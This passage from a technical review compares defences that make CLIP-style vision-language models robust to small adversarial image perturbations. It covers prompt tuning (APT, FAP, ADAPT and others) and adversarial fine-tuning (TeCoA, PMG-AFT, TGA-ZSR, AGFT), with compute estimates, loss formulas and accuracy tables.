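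The 49.9 days therefore probably reflect the program more than the method. The ratio between the runs is a better guide, because it comes mainly from the 80-fold difference in the number of images, which a faster program would not remove. If the image encoder limited the program's speed, the long prompt would slow AdvVP down and probably increase the ratio somewhat in FAP's favour, but the time saved would shrink from seven weeks to a day or two.

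### Measured times for other methods

Cui and colleagues timed four ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on all of ImageNet with a two-step attack, using two RTX 3090 GPUs. TeCoA is the simplest. AGFT uses the same form of loss but replaces the class labels with softened predictions from the original CLIP, which takes one more forward pass. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR add supervision from clean images and the original CLIP, which takes extra forward and backward passes. Their counts cover only the update passes, so the units below include 4 more for the attack.

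| Method | Units per image | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 7 | 23.45 |
| AGFT | 8 | 25.96 |
| PMG-AFT | 11 | 34.36 |
| TGA-ZSR | 11 | 39.78 |

The formula fits these times fairly well. From TeCoA to PMG-AFT, each additional unit adds about 2.7 minutes. At that rate, TeCoA's seven units would take 19 minutes, leaving four minutes for loading images and other work. TGA-ZSR takes longer than expected from its passes because, as Cui and colleagues explain, it also computes attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that match the class description.

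The reported minutes probably include the time spent making the adversarial images. If they did not, PMG-AFT would need 7 units to TeCoA's 3 and should take more than twice as long, but it took only 47% longer.

Ten epochs of TeCoA take 3.9 hours on the two GPUs, or 7.8 GPU-hours. AdvVP's long prompt needs 31 units per image instead of TeCoA's 7, so training it with the same software should take about 34 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on one GPU. The 49.9-day run used about 1,200 GPU-hours, which leaves a factor of 35 unexplained. The hardware cannot account for much of this difference, because the A40 and the RTX 3090 use the same NVIDIA chip design.

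*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports times for a ten-step attack on four A6000 GPUs. The paper is from a different group than the one behind FAP. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| ImageNet images per class | Images | Time per epoch | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 9 minutes | 9.3 |
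| 50 | 50,000 | 1.15 hours | 12 |
| All | 1.28 million | 2.25 hours | 158 |

In the first three rows, an epoch takes roughly 1.5 minutes plus another 1.5 minutes per thousand images. At that rate, an epoch on all of ImageNet would take about 32 hours, not the 2.25 hours in the last row. The last row may come from a different method or a faster program, but the table does not show what was timed.

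If the timing is for the paper's own method, MMCoA, it is slow partly because MMCoA trains both encoders and also attacks the class descriptions by replacing words in them. The formula leaves out this extra work. On two GPUs, the same table gives 40 minutes per epoch for CIFAR10 and 1.3 hours for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. Both work out at about 21 images per second, much closer to the first three rows than to the last.

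Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), who developed TGA-ZSR and a successor to it, give a more recent figure in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. Fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet with a two-step attack took them 3 to 4 hours on an RTX 3090. If they trained for ten epochs, they processed 70 to 90 images per second. Cui and colleagues' times for TGA-ZSR imply about 270 images per second per GPU on the same type of card. Training speeds from two papers can therefore differ by a factor of three or more, even with similar methods and hardware.

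A published training time also usually covers a single run, while developing a defence takes many. Cui and colleagues tried 20 combinations of AGFT's two main settings. At 8.7 GPU-hours each, training all of them would take about 170 GPU-hours. They suggest a shorter search that adjusts one setting at a time and reaches their chosen values in five runs, or about 43 GPU-hours. Zhou, Bai and colleagues tuned TeCoA's learning rate over a hundredfold range and trained for between 10 and 30 epochs.

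### Making training cheaper

Reducing the number of attack steps saves the most per image. Going from ten steps to two cuts fine-tuning from 23 units to 7 and prompt tuning from 22 to 6. Training against a weaker attack could leave the model open to stronger ones, but Cui and colleagues' results show little sign of that at 1/255. TeCoA, trained against a two-step attack, averaged 38.5% accuracy against a 20-step attack and 37.0% under AutoAttack. This evidence is indirect because they did not also train the same model against a ten-step attack.

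A single-step attack would reduce the compute to 5 and 4 units, but it is riskier. In experiments on CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step attacks resisted that attack but had 0% accuracy under PGD. The risk is probably smaller at 1/255, because a single step treats the loss as linear, and the loss deviates less from linear over a smaller range. A defender who tries single-step training should still test the model with a multi-step attack during training, since accuracy against the training attack would not reveal the failure.

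Adversarial images can also be generated just once, before training. AdvPT, described by Zhou, Bai and colleagues, does this and then learns a text prompt to match the images' embeddings. The image encoder stays frozen, so the program can store the embeddings and never run the encoder again. Over ten epochs, this cuts the computation on images by about 90%. In their tests, AdvPT reached 66.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 and 44.2% on CIFAR100, compared with 85.1% and 60.7% for TeCoA. The stored images also cannot be updated as the prompt changes. Cui and colleagues object that AdvPT assumes an attacker without access to the prompt.

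Storing text embeddings has no such drawback when the class descriptions are fixed, as they are in AdvVP and TeCoA. Methods that learn a text prompt save less computation, because every update changes the prompt and the program has to encode all the classes again. It can still reuse the new embeddings for every attack step until the next update. With 1,000 classes, large batches also help, because each round of text encoding covers more images.

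Smaller pictures reduce the number of tokens. At 160 pixels, ViT-B/32 has 25 patches instead of 49, which roughly halves the compute for a pass. But CLIP learned the positions of its patches on a seven-by-seven grid, so the defender has to adapt them to a five-by-five one. Robustness learned at one size also may not hold at another. With 200 prompt tokens, the saving is only about 10%, because most of the sequence is prompt. Datasets of small pictures, such as Tiny-ImageNet, don't reduce the compute per image if the program enlarges each picture to 224 pixels before encoding it.

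Stopping training once robust accuracy levels off saves the compute for the remaining epochs and may reduce robustness only slightly. Zhou, Bai and colleagues found that, with 50 images per class, TeCoA's robust accuracy rose and then levelled off within ten epochs, while its clean accuracy fell before settling.

Training on fewer images cuts the cost far more, but also loses more accuracy under attack. Zhou, Bai and colleagues also trained TeCoA on different amounts of ImageNet and tested it against a combined attack on images and class descriptions. Average accuracy was 4.6% for undefended CLIP, and also for TeCoA with one image per class. It rose to 6.4% with five images per class, 15.0% with 50 and 20.0% with the whole dataset. Training on 50 images per class, about 4% of ImageNet, therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full dataset's gain at roughly 1/25 of the cost.

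When training sets are this small, testing can take more compute than training. A 100-step attack takes about 200 units per image, so one test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes about 10 million units. Training AdvVP with the short prompt for ten epochs on 16 images per class takes about 1 million.

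## Tuning prompts with a few labelled images per class

Training on fewer images reduces computation and labelling. Researchers often use 16 labelled images per class, or 592 images for the 37 breeds in OxfordPets and 16,000 for ImageNet. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* reports that AdvVP's results did not improve even when the training set grew from one image per class to 16.

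The paper attributes AdvVP's weakness to its fixed class descriptions and the absence of clean pictures from its loss. If attacks tend to push pictures of Siamese cats towards the embedding of "Birman", the visual prompt cannot move the two descriptions apart, so it has to bring each picture back. The prompt also has to learn both what the classes look like and how to resist the attack, using the same few altered pictures.

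### Learning the words around the class name

A learned text prompt replaces "a photo of a" with $M$ vectors. The text for class $j$ becomes

$$t_j=[V]_1[V]_2\cdots[V]_M[C_j]$$

where $[C_j]$ is the class name. Each vector has 512 numbers, the same as a word in CLIP's text encoder, so a prompt of 16 vectors has 8,192 values to learn. AdvVP's smaller prompt has nine times as many. With both encoders frozen, a text prompt has no effect on the image embeddings. It only moves the class embeddings, and with them the boundaries between classes.

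Two methods, AdvPT and APT, apply adversarial training to such prompts. AdvPT comes from *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023), and APT from *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024). They differ mainly in how they obtain their adversarial images.

AdvPT makes its adversarial images once, before training, and keeps only their embeddings. The attack uses PGD to maximise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. According to *NAP-Tuning* (2025), training adjusts the text vectors to raise the similarity between each stored embedding and the text embedding of its correct class.

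APT makes new adversarial images for every update, using the current text prompt. Li and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. Attacking with the fixed prompt "a photo of a" worked much worse, though it would let the program reuse the images' embeddings, as AdvPT does. Perturbing the word vectors as well as the images brought no further benefit.

A separate experiment by Li and colleagues helps to explain why. They tested six classification prompts against attacks using the same six prompts, on 11 datasets. For five of the classification prompts, the attack was strongest when it used the same prompt, and for the sixth, the same-prompt attack was within 0.06 points of the strongest. When the classifier used "this is a photo of a" and the attacker used random letters, robust accuracy was 3.26 points higher than under the strongest attack. Training probably weakens stored adversarial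 images in the same way, by moving the prompt away from the one used to make them.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods under the same conditions in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*. With 16 images per class and a perturbation budget of 4/255, AdvPT averaged 52.96% accuracy on clean images and 13.13% under PGD, while APT averaged 51.06% and 20.26%. Making new attacks for each update therefore lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised accuracy under PGD by about seven.

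### APT from one image per class to the full dataset

Li and colleagues applied APT to a CLIP image encoder that had already been fine-tuned with TeCoA on all of ImageNet, because neither APT nor the other lightweight methods they tried made the original CLIP much more robust. An attack can probably move the original encoder's image embeddings so far that no arrangement of class embeddings would give the right label. APT therefore relies on ImageNet's 1.28 million images as well as its own few labelled images per class.

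The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets, on clean images and under a 100-step attack at 4/255. All the methods use the same hardened encoder. With a hand-written prompt, it averages 33.0% on clean images and 10.3% under attack. "All" means the full training set, except for ImageNet, where Li and colleagues were limited to 100 images per class.

| Images per class (clean / robust, %) | Visual prompt | New linear layer | APT, shared prompt | APT, one prompt per class |
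|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| All | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

A single image per class improves robustness by only about one point at this budget, but at 1/255 it raises robust accuracy from 32.1% to 35.1%. Giving each class its own prompt vectors multiplies the number of values to learn by the number of classes, which hurts when each class has one image but helps when each has many.

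The linear layer, included for comparison, is an ordinary classifier that replaces the text encoder and sits on top of the frozen image encoder. When trained on 16 images per class, it is slightly more robust than either version of APT, but the text prompt does better with one or four. A shared prompt also works with any new class name, whereas the linear layer has outputs only for the classes in its training set.

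Li and colleagues report that APT with just one learned vector beats hand-written prompts by an average of 13 points in clean accuracy and 8.5 points in robustness at 4/255. The learned vectors are hard to interpret. The nearest word to the vector learned for flowers was "wannabe", and for aircraft it was "strategic".

Part of the improvement comes from fitting the prompt to the task rather than from adversarial training. Compared with prompts trained on clean images, APT gained 11.2 points of robustness on flowers and lost 2.3 points of clean accuracy. On StanfordCars, it gained 4.9 points of robustness and lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy.

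Li and colleagues tested on four more datasets, bringing the total to 15. The new ones show ImageNet classes in different kinds of pictures, such as sketches. On all four, a shared prompt tuned on 16 ImageNet images per class was 0.3 to 1.6 points more robust than the hand-written prompt, while prompts tuned separately for each class were less robust than the hand-written one.

### Why a text prompt adds almost nothing to prediction

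The learned vectors stay fixed after training, so a program can compute the class embeddings once and store them, as it would for a hand-written prompt. For 1,000 classes it stores 512,000 numbers, or about 2 MB. Each prediction then takes one pass through the image encoder, which needs about 4.3 billion multiplications, and one dot product per class, which adds about half a million in total. Once the embeddings are stored, a learned prompt needs no more computation than a hand-written one.

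### FAP: linked prompts and a three-part loss

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* proposes FAP, which learns prompts for both the image and text encoders. It starts from the original CLIP rather than a hardened encoder. The standard version adds two prompt tokens to each of the first nine layers of both encoders. It learns the visual tokens $P_v$ directly and computes the text tokens from them with a learned linear map, $P_t=h(P_v)$. The extra visual tokens lengthen the image encoder's sequence from 50 to 52, which adds about 4% to the computation for each prediction.

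Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the image embeddings of a clean picture $x$ and its adversarial version $\tilde x$, and let $p(x)$ and $p(\tilde x)$ be the class probabilities that CLIP computes from them. The loss is

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(\cos(z,\tilde z)+1\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(\tilde x)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean picture, which trains the prompts to classify. The KL term does not use the label, and is small when the clean and adversarial pictures have similar class probabilities. The attack during training can maximise the same KL term, and then the label is used only in the cross-entropy.

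The middle factor pushes the two image embeddings apart, even though an attack also works by moving the embedding. According to the paper, prompts trained without this factor can lower the loss by making the training attack produce very small changes, from which the model learns little. With the factor, the clean and adversarial embeddings formed separate groups, and the text prompt had to learn to classify both correctly.

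These two aims are compatible because the class probabilities depend on only part of the embedding. For 37 breeds, the differences between class embeddings span at most 36 of the 512 dimensions. Two image embeddings can differ in the other 476 dimensions and still give identical probabilities.

The main test of FAP splits each dataset's classes into "base" and "new" groups. The prompts are trained on 16 images from each base class and tested on both groups. The baselines AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe extend AdvVP with learned text prompts. AdvVLP learns the visual and text prompts independently, while AdvMaPLe derives the visual prompt from the text prompt. The averages below cover 11 datasets at 1/255.

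| Method | Clean, base | Robust, base | Clean, new | Robust, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 31.68% | 14.43% | 30.39% | 13.36% |
| AdvVLP | 58.95% | 32.37% | 46.92% | 21.61% |
| AdvMaPLe | 60.38% | 30.69% | 46.18% | 20.25% |
| FAP | 70.52% | 38.05% | 49.58% | 21.86% |

The two baselines that learn text prompts already achieve most of FAP's improvement over AdvVP. FAP adds almost six points of robustness on base classes, but on new classes it leads AdvVLP by only 0.25 points. The standard deviations across runs are 2.57 and 3.86 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable on new classes. AdvVP's very high learning rate may also account for some of its deficit.

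*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern for prompts trained on ImageNet. On OxfordPets, under a ten-step attack, AdvVP was 22.95% accurate, while AdvVLP, AdvMaPLe and FAP reached 42.19%, 43.58% and 43.85%. FAP's loss seems to help mainly on the training classes, while learning the text prompts also helps on other classes.

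### What each part of FAP's loss contributes

The paper also repeats the base-to-new test with different losses:

| Loss | Clean, base | Robust, base | Clean, new | Robust, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA only | 57.96% | 30.10% | 43.73% | 19.01% |
| Clean term and TeCoA | 48.18% | 26.57% | 36.52% | 16.41% |
| Clean term and KL | 71.20% | 37.70% | 49.52% | 21.18% |
| Clean term, KL and separation | 70.60% | 39.15% | 51.79% | 23.65% |

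Adding a clean term to the TeCoA loss lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images, which is surprising because a clean term had fixed AdvVP's failed run on the texture dataset. The large improvement came from replacing TeCoA with the KL term. Pushing the embeddings apart added another 1.5 points of robustness on base classes and 2.5 on new ones. Both gains are within the normal variation between FAP's runs, so the evidence for this part of the loss is weak.

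Using mean squared error instead of cosine similarity to push the embeddings apart raised clean accuracy on base classes to 77.73% but cut robustness to 20.34%.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.5 increased robust accuracy on base classes from 36.31% to 41.38% and reduced clean accuracy from 71.95% to 68.44%. At 3.5, both were lower than at 2.5.

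Adding prompts to more layers helped more than making the prompts longer. In a test on StanfordCars, going from two layers to 12 raised robust accuracy from 19.0% to 57.3%. Lengthening the prompts from two tokens to 12 raised it only from 56.9% to 61.8%.

### Instability when the text prompt controls the visual one

FAP computes the text prompt from the visual one because computing the visual prompt from the text one sometimes made training fail. At certain moderate values of $\lambda$, the KL term fell to zero early in training while the loss on clean pictures stayed high. With the learned text prompt, the model gave clean and adversarial pictures the same probabilities but classified neither correctly. This would happen if all the classes had identical text embeddings, since every picture, attacked or not, would then receive the same probability for every class.

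The failure was severe on OxfordPets and mild on Caltech101. The value of $\lambda$ that caused it varied between datasets, so a defender who tries only a few values could easily miss it. Deriving the text prompt from the visual one restricts how the text can change, which kept the KL term from reaching zero in the paper's experiments.

### Consistency with a frozen copy of CLIP

In *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tried to stop prompts from overfitting by using a frozen copy of CLIP as a reference. Their method, CAPT, learns independent prompts in both encoders on top of a TeCoA-hardened model. Its loss has a clean term and two KL terms, one pulling predictions on adversarial images towards the tuned model's own predictions on clean images and the other pulling them towards the frozen model's.

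A weight $\alpha$ on the frozen model's term is supposed to reflect how reliable that model is. For a single picture, the printed formula simplifies to

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{frozen}}}}{e^{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{frozen}}}+e^{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{tuned}}}}=\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{frozen}}+p_{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that each model gives the correct class. If the frozen model gives it 90% and the tuned model 30%, the frozen model's weight is only 0.25. The formula therefore favours the less reliable model, the reverse of its stated purpose. Either the paper omits a minus sign or the weighting helps for a different reason.

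CAPT's reported gains over APT at 4/255 are large. With 16 ImageNet images per class, CAPT reached 60.98% clean and 21.73% robust accuracy, compared with 40.78% and 12.17% for APT. That would make the hardened encoder about as accurate on clean images as the original CLIP, for which Liu and colleagues give 59.69%. The results at 1/255 are less favourable. With one image per class, CAPT's robust accuracy on OxfordPets was 41.53%, well below the 58.63% of a hand-written prompt.

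In an ablation on StanfordCars, training only on adversarial images, as APT does, gave 44.35% clean and 36.70% robust accuracy. CAPT's full loss, which adds consistency terms, raised clean accuracy to 76.07% but slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 35.65%.

### Several prompts, or ordinary words

Zhao and colleagues kept APT's loss but changed the number of prompts. Their method, known as AMPT or MoAPT, learns up to eight text prompts of 16 vectors each. A small network computes a weight for each prompt from the image embedding, and the method uses these weights to combine the prompts' class embeddings. The text encoder still runs only once per prompt and class, so prediction still takes little compute.

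In a preliminary test on five datasets, two prompts of 16 vectors were 3.88 points more robust than one prompt of 32. Going from two prompts to four added only 0.34 points. The full method's advantage over APT was also small with 16 images per class. Its accuracy under PGD averaged 20.94% across 11 datasets, compared with 20.26% for APT.

With full training sets, the average rose from 23.69% to 25.85%, but over half of that gain comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Without EuroSAT, the average gain is about one point. APT's score on EuroSAT looks unreliable because it is higher under AutoAttack (29.79%) than under PGD (24.51%), though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

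Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, replaced learned vectors with words from CLIP's own vocabulary. A user can type these "defence words" after an ordinary prompt without access to the model's internals. The search has two steps:

1. For each position, rank the vocabulary by how much a word should raise the probability of the correct class on adversarial pictures, according to the gradient, and keep the best candidates.
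2. Combine the top-ranked words from all positions, then the second-ranked words, and so on. Choose the combination that best balances accuracy on adversarial pictures with consistency on clean ones.

The second step shortens the search by testing only words of equal rank together, so it could miss a better combination. With 16 images per class at 4/255, the words raised average robust accuracy from 10.08% to 13.77%. The paper's version of APT reached 11.24%, but that was after the researchers had replaced its learned vectors with the nearest words. Li and colleagues' original version reached 20.2% in a similar test.

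Restricting prompts to words may help when data is very scarce, because choosing a few words leaves less room to overfit than adjusting thousands of numbers. With one image per class, the defence words reached 12.58%, compared with 11.4% for Li and colleagues' learned vectors. The chosen words do not form a sentence, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each dataset needs its own set of words.

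### Prompts that depend on the image

Liu and colleagues argue that a prompt shared by all images cannot adapt to the attack on each one. Their method, CLBP, trains small networks in advance to generate prompts at prediction time. One network turns the class embeddings into a visual prompt, and another uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the text prompt. CLBP does this for 32 randomly altered copies of each image and combines the predictions.

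CLBP's reported accuracy on OxfordPets is 81.68% under a ten-step attack at 1/255, almost twice FAP's. This figure is probably too high, because ten steps may not be enough to find a strong attack on a method that alters its input at random. CLBP also needs more computation per prediction than a fixed text prompt, because its text changes with each image and the final class embeddings cannot be stored and reused. Defences that tune a prompt on each test image have the same drawback.

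### Unseen classes and the need for labels

Longer training can make a prompt less robust on classes it has not seen. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on attacked Caltech101 images during prompt tuning. The loss stayed stable for the base classes but rose steadily for the new ones. The gap between the losses on attacked and clean images also widened, but only for the new classes, so the prompt was losing robustness on them as well as general accuracy.

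ADAPT is meant to keep the main prompt from relying on shortcuts, which are features that separate the training classes under attack but don't help with other classes. It trains additional "decoy" prompts to pick up these shortcuts. The decoys learn to classify the adversarial images while moving away from the ordinary class descriptions. The main prompt learns from the same images but has to stay close to the ordinary descriptions and orthogonal to the decoys. ADAPT discards the decoys after training.

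Chen, Zhuang and colleagues tested this with 16 images per base class at 4/255. In the table, ADAPT-M is a version that also learns visual prompts. The averages cover 11 datasets.

| Method | Robust, base | Clean, new | Robust, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA encoder, no tuning | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| APT | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
| ADAPT | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| FAP | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% |
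| ADAPT-M | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% |

All four tuning methods almost double robustness on the base classes. On new classes, APT is considerably worse than no tuning, ADAPT is slightly worse, and FAP is about the same. Only ADAPT-M improves robustness on new classes, and it still loses a little clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack on ten of the datasets, its new-class lead over the untuned encoder shrinks to 0.6 points (13.79% against 13.18%).

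Both of ADAPT's constraints seem to help. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered robust accuracy on new classes from 15.65% to 13.16%, and removing the pull towards ordinary descriptions lowered it to 12.54%. The shortcut explanation is less certain, because the right-angle constraint applies to the average of the class embeddings, while the choice between classes depends on their differences, where a shortcut could remain.

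Defenders without labels for their own task can train on a proxy dataset, but the benefit is small and depends on the proxy. Li and colleagues tuned APT on 100 ImageNet pictures per class and tested it on ten other datasets. Average robust accuracy rose from 10.4% to 12.1%, and OxfordPets accounted for over two-fifths of the gain. Zhao and colleagues instead tuned on all of Caltech101 and tested on nine other datasets. Their figures for a hand-written prompt average 6.7% robust accuracy, compared with 3.39% for APT and 4.89% for their own method, a mixture of prompts. Both learned prompts therefore made the model easier to attack. They also reduced its clean accuracy, from 27.4% to 14.75% with APT and 18.39% with the mixture.

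## Fine-tuning the image encoder with class labels

A prompt trained on a proxy dataset gives little protection on other tasks. Adversarial fine-tuning protects more because it can change all 88 million weights of the image encoder. One fine-tuned encoder can then serve many tasks, and users can still change the list of classes. But the new weights may damage what CLIP learned from its 400 million image-text pairs.

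In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-Language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP on ImageNet with visual prompts and with fine-tuning, using the same loss for both. Averaged over 15 datasets, the version with 100 prompt tokens reached 54.70% accuracy on clean images and 32.29% under AutoAttack, while the fine-tuned version reached 62.14% and 42.72%. Doubling the number of prompt tokens raised robust accuracy by only 0.33 points, so a longer prompt would not close the gap.

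Training a visual prompt may be faster in practice than fine-tuning. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, an epoch on Tiny-ImageNet took 364 seconds for a visual prompt and 551 seconds for fine-tuning. Based on the number of passes, the prompt should have been slower, so something other than the encoder probably limited training speed. The prompt was much less robust, with 18.27% accuracy under PGD-10 compared with 26.96% for fine-tuning.

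### Training with the TeCoA loss

The procedure and the loss are the same as for AdvVP, except that each update changes the image encoder's weights $\theta$ instead of a prompt. The text encoder stays frozen, so descriptions of classes outside the training set keep their original embeddings.

Cui and colleagues trained for ten epochs on ImageNet in batches of 256, with a two-step attack whose step size equals $\varepsilon$. Their learning rate starts at 0.0004, while other papers start between 0.00001 and 0.0001. A higher rate generally moves the weights further from the original CLIP, so two papers can get quite different results from the same loss.

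The defender also has to choose the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. In Cui and colleagues' tests, TeCoA trained at 1/255 averaged 56.93% accuracy on clean images, 38.51% under PGD at 1/255 and only 6.75% under PGD at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 14.84% but lowered clean accuracy to 38.20%. Training with a larger budget is therefore worthwhile only if attacks of that size are a real concern.

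### Overfitting to the proxy dataset

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and TeCoA pulls all their embeddings towards the embedding of one short description. A picture of a Siamese cat also shows a pose and a background, which CLIP's embedding may reflect because captions often mention such things. The loss doesn't reward keeping this information, so training can discard it. The loss also keeps pushing the image's embedding away from "Persian cat", even though the two breeds are similar and CLIP originally placed them close together.

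In Cui and colleagues' results, TeCoA raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.5% to 63.5% but lowered the average on the other 14 datasets from 66.7% to 56.5%. On photographs of food, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.2%.

TeCoA's robustness transferred to other datasets better than its clean accuracy did. Its accuracy under PGD was 41.3% on ImageNet and 38.3% on the other datasets, which is 65% and 68% of its clean accuracy. The attack therefore removed no larger a share of its accuracy on them than on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was lower on the other datasets because the model recognised fewer of their clean images.

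Cui and colleagues also compared the five classes that each model ranked highest for an image. The lists from TeCoA and the original CLIP had an average overlap of 48%, measured as shared classes divided by all classes on either list. That corresponds to about three shared classes out of five.

Ordinary fine-tuning also overfits, but less than adversarial fine-tuning. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuning on clean Tiny-ImageNet images lowered average clean accuracy from 60.0% to 54.8%, while adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA lowered it to 47.0%. Adversarial fine-tuning also moved the weights further from their original values than clean fine-tuning did.

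A smaller proxy dataset makes the problem worse. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, trained TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet. On the 14 datasets besides ImageNet that they share with Cui and colleagues, their version averaged 45.1% on clean images and 28.1% under PGD. Cui and colleagues' version, trained on ImageNet, averaged 56.5% and 38.3%. The learning rates and the number of PGD steps in testing also differed, but both gaps exceed ten points, which is more than most of the gains from changing the loss.

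### PMG-AFT: staying close to the original predictions

PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning) adds two terms to the TeCoA loss. Let $\tilde x$ be the adversarial version of an image $x$, $p_\theta$ the class probabilities from the model in training, and $p_0$ those from a frozen copy of CLIP. The loss is

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_0(\tilde x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

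with both weights set to 1. The $\alpha$ term keeps predictions close to the frozen copy's, and the $\beta$ term makes the model treat clean and adversarial images alike.

In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, TeCoA averaged 46.99% on clean images and 26.96% under PGD-10. Adding the frozen copy's predictions mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose to 58.28%, while robust accuracy rose to 28.44%. Adding the $\beta$ term as well lowered clean accuracy to 55.72% but raised robust accuracy to 32.04%, so most of the robustness gain came from consistency within the new model. Matching image embeddings by squared distance, instead of matching class probabilities, gave only 38.32% clean and 22.90% robust accuracy.

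One weakness of the design is that the frozen copy receives the adversarial image. The two models are identical at the start of training, so an image that fools one also fools the other, and the frozen copy can then train the model towards a wrong answer. The label term has to counteract this.

These models were trained on Tiny-ImageNet images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The paper reports two attack steps during training in one place and ten in another. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT's accuracy fell to 17.91% and TeCoA's to 10.33%.

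Yu and colleagues retrained PMG-AFT on the same dataset and got a very different model, with 46.60% clean accuracy and 30.78% under AutoAttack. The original paper used half their learning rate, which may have kept the model's weights closer to CLIP's and so preserved clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### TGA-ZSR: keeping attention on the right regions

TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness) starts from an observation about where an attack does its damage. Yu and colleagues compared the features of each image patch with the text embedding of the correct class, which gives a map of the regions that match the description:

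$$A(x)=f_g(x)\,g(t_y)^{\top}$$

Here $f_g(x)$ holds the features of all the patches, before the encoder combines them into a single embedding. The map was usually brightest on the object for clean images, but for adversarial images the bright region often moved to the background or another object, or disappeared.

Their loss penalises such shifts:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}+\alpha\,\big\|A_\theta(\tilde x)-A_0(x)\big\|_2+\beta\,\big\|A_\theta(x)-A_0(x)\big\|_2$$

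The $\alpha$ term compares the new model's map of the adversarial image with the original CLIP's map of the clean one. The $\beta$ term compares the two models' maps of the clean image.

Yu and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on Tiny-ImageNet with two attack steps at 1/255. It averaged 56.44% accuracy on clean images and 42.09% under a 100-step PGD attack, almost ten points above PMG-AFT on both measures. But under AutoAttack it scored 30.86%, almost the same as PMG-AFT's 30.78%.

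The AutoAttack figure also comes from a different model. Yu and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.009 for that test and do not report the resulting model's clean accuracy. It was probably lower, since removing the $\beta$ term altogether in their ablation reduced clean accuracy from 56.48% to 49.96% and accuracy under PGD from 41.96% to 31.71%. A single TGA-ZSR model may therefore not achieve both 56% clean accuracy and 31% accuracy under AutoAttack.

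In the 2026 journal extension, Yu and colleagues noted that the original maps sometimes highlight irrelevant regions. Their new version, Comp-TGA, computes a second map from the sentence "This is not a photo of a [class]", which is meant to pick out the background. It then reverses this map and multiplies the two together, element by element:

$$A_{\text{comp}}=A\odot(1-A_{\text{non}})$$

Comp-TGA averaged 55.44% on clean images and 44.46% under PGD. It reached 31.41% under AutoAttack, again with a smaller $\beta$, while the repeated runs of TGA-ZSR averaged 30.77%. The second map therefore added 2.4 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack.

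### AGFT: replacing labels with CLIP's own predictions

AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) changes the training target instead of adding terms to the loss. For each clean image, a frozen copy of CLIP computes the cosine similarity $s_k^0$ to every class description. These similarities give a target probability for each class:

$$q_k=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_k^0/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\gamma s_j^0/\tau)},\qquad L=-\sum_k q_k\log p_\theta(k\mid\tilde x)$$

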